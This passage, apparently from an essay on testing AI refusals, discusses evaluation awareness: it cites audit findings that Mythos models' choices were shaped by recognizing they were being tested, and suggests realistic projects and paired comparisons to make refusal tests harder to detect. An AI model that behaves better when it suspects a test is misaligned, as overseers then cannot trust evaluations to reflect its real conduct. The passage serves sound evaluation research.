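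Models may also recognize a test and behave better than they would with a real operator. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior. Those audits are not refusal tests, but a blunt request for malware in an otherwise empty project might look at least as artificial.

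OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The same caution applies to refusal tests. Basing these tests on disclosed cases, and including old files and half-finished work in the project, might make them harder for a model to recognize as tests. A tester could check whether the setting affects refusals by running the same request in an empty project and in a realistic one, then comparing the refusal rates.
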